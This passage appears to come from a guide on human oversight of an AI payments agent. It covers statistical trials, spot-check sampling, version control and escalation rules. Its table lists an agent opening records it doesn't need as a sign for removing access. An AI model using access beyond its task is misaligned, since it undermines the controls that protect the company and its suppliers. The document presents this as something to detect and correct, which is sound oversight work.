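Requiring a trial with no errors will often fail an agent that meets the standard. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 actions without an error. If the company instead checks 7,800 actions and allows up to three errors, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 45%. The company must choose the size of the trial beforehand, because extending it whenever an error turns up gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

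The checks also have to be thorough. If checkers catch only 70% of errors, 3,000 checks that find none support a true error rate below about 0.14%. The company would need almost 4,300 such checks to support a rate below 0.1%. Payments that share a possible cause of error still count as little more than one check.

At the example agent's illustrative error rate of 0.2%, 3,000 thorough checks would find about six errors. That result would support an error rate below roughly 0.4%, at which the break-even amount is €10,700. The company could therefore begin by reviewing payments above €10,000 and raise that threshold towards €21,400 as the evidence grew.

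The second step, raising the threshold from €10,000 to €21,400, saves only about €660 a month. Another 3,000 checks at €12 each would cost €36,000, which that saving would take four and a half years to cover. The big saving comes from ending full review, which costs €120,000 a month. A company that starts with full review is already paying for the checks it needs, so it should record the results carefully from the first day to avoid paying for more checks later.

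#### Where counting doesn't work

The company makes only 50 payments a month above €100,000. Collecting 3,000 of them would take five years, and the company would have replaced the agent several times by then. A good record on €300 invoices can't substitute for one on large payments, because large payments involve different contracts and attract more determined fraudsters. The company should therefore keep requiring human approval for the largest payments until it has a better reason to stop than a run of successes.

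Changes to suppliers' bank details are even less suitable. At an illustrative 30 a month, 3,000 changes would take more than eight years to accumulate. The rule also assumes that the error rate stays the same once people stop checking. That may be roughly true of honest mistakes, but criminals who learn that nobody confirms new accounts will send more false details.

### Checking what nobody reviews

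After relaxing a trigger, the company needs to know if the agent gets worse. It can find out by spot-checking payments that nobody reviewed, which costs €1,200 a month for a random sample of 100. A sample of that size will probably reveal a sharp rise in errors but can easily miss a gradual one. If the error rate jumped from 0.2% to 2%, the company would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error within the month. If the rate only doubled to 0.4%, the chance would be 33%, compared with 18% if nothing had changed.

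The sample costs more than the €660 the company saves with its higher threshold, but it guards against a much larger loss. At an error rate of 2%, the company would lose about €94,000 a month on payments below €10,000 alone, instead of €9,400.

One error in the sample is weak evidence that the error rate has risen, because at the normal rate the company would find one about twice a year by chance. It should look for the cause and carry on. Two errors in the same month would happen by chance less than once in four years, so they justify tightening the limits straight away.

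### What restarts the count

Three thousand correct payments are evidence only about the system that made them. A new model, tool or prompt changes that system and may change how it handles the same invoice, so the company should restart the count after any of these changes.

A firm may not always know that its AI system has changed. Members of the AI Consortium noted in February that firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice, and in June that the models inside one system can change independently. A firm should ask its supplier for advance notice and, where possible, the right to stay on a fixed version. The payment system can also record which version proposed each payment, so that the firm can count each version's results separately.

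Restarting conflicts with how firms run agents. McKinsey observes that agents in live use often need adjusting every couple of days. The example agent makes about 1,000 payments in two days, and 1,000 payments without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 0.3%. A company that changed the prompt that often would never reach 3,000 payments on a single version.

One remedy is to group changes into monthly or quarterly releases. Another is to replay old cases. The company keeps several thousand past payments whose correct treatment it knows, including every error it has found, and runs the new version on them overnight without authority to pay. This costs little and quickly exposes serious faults. It won't reveal problems with a new tool that wasn't used for the old payments, and an agent that engineers have tuned on these cases will do better on them than on new ones.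 After a replay without errors, the company can return to its €10,000 threshold for a few weeks instead of to full review.

### Signs that should bring the human back

The company should tighten human review quickly, and partly automatically, but relax it slowly, because tightening by mistake means paying for some unnecessary reviews, while relaxing by mistake can cost the company a large payment. The table gives possible rules for the example agent, with illustrative amounts.

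| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| Two errors in a monthly sample of 100 | Lower the threshold to €1,000 until someone finds the cause |
| A new model, tool or prompt | Replay past payments, then use the €10,000 threshold |
| The monthly checks lapse | Return to the €10,000 threshold automatically |
| The agent opens records it doesn't need | Remove its access and hold its payments |
| Reviewers reject far more payments than usual | Check recent unreviewed payments of the same kind |
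| More suppliers complain, or the same ones call back | Trace the complaints to their cause |

A firm deciding whether to relax human intervention should also look at complaints, because its own measures can look good while the service gets worse. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* gives the example of a chatbot that handles 90% of disputes without passing them to staff. If customers call back three days later with the problem unsolved, each dispute may cost more than it did before the chatbot.

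When a sign appears, staff need a procedure. In June, one group in the AI Consortium proposed four steps: identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up in practice, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. If the example agent paid two invoices twice, the type would be duplicate payment and the signal would be matching invoice numbers. The evidence would be the payment records and the agent's log, and the control would be to hold any payment with an invoice number that had appeared before. The agent could still pay all other invoices. Consortium members warned in February that a kill switch could itself do damage if it stopped a system that other payments depended on.

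A company also needs enough people to do the reviews. A threshold of €1,000 would send 3,000 payments a month to review, about five people's work. A company that has gone from sixteen reviewers to two can't quickly find the extra staff, so it should keep a list of accounts staff who know how to review payments and give them some practice. McKinsey describes firms that cut staff quickly after adopting AI, saw service quality collapse and had to return to human support. Sisodia raises a slower version of the same problem, in which AI takes over the routine work junior employees used to learn from, and the firm later runs short of people who can judge the AI's output.

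A manager whose bonus depends on cutting review costs should not decide whether to raise the threshold. Someone from risk or internal audit could approve each increase, with the evidence and an expiry date on record, while anyone who monitors the agent could lower the threshold. If nobody renews an increase by its expiry date, the payment system should automatically restore the old threshold.
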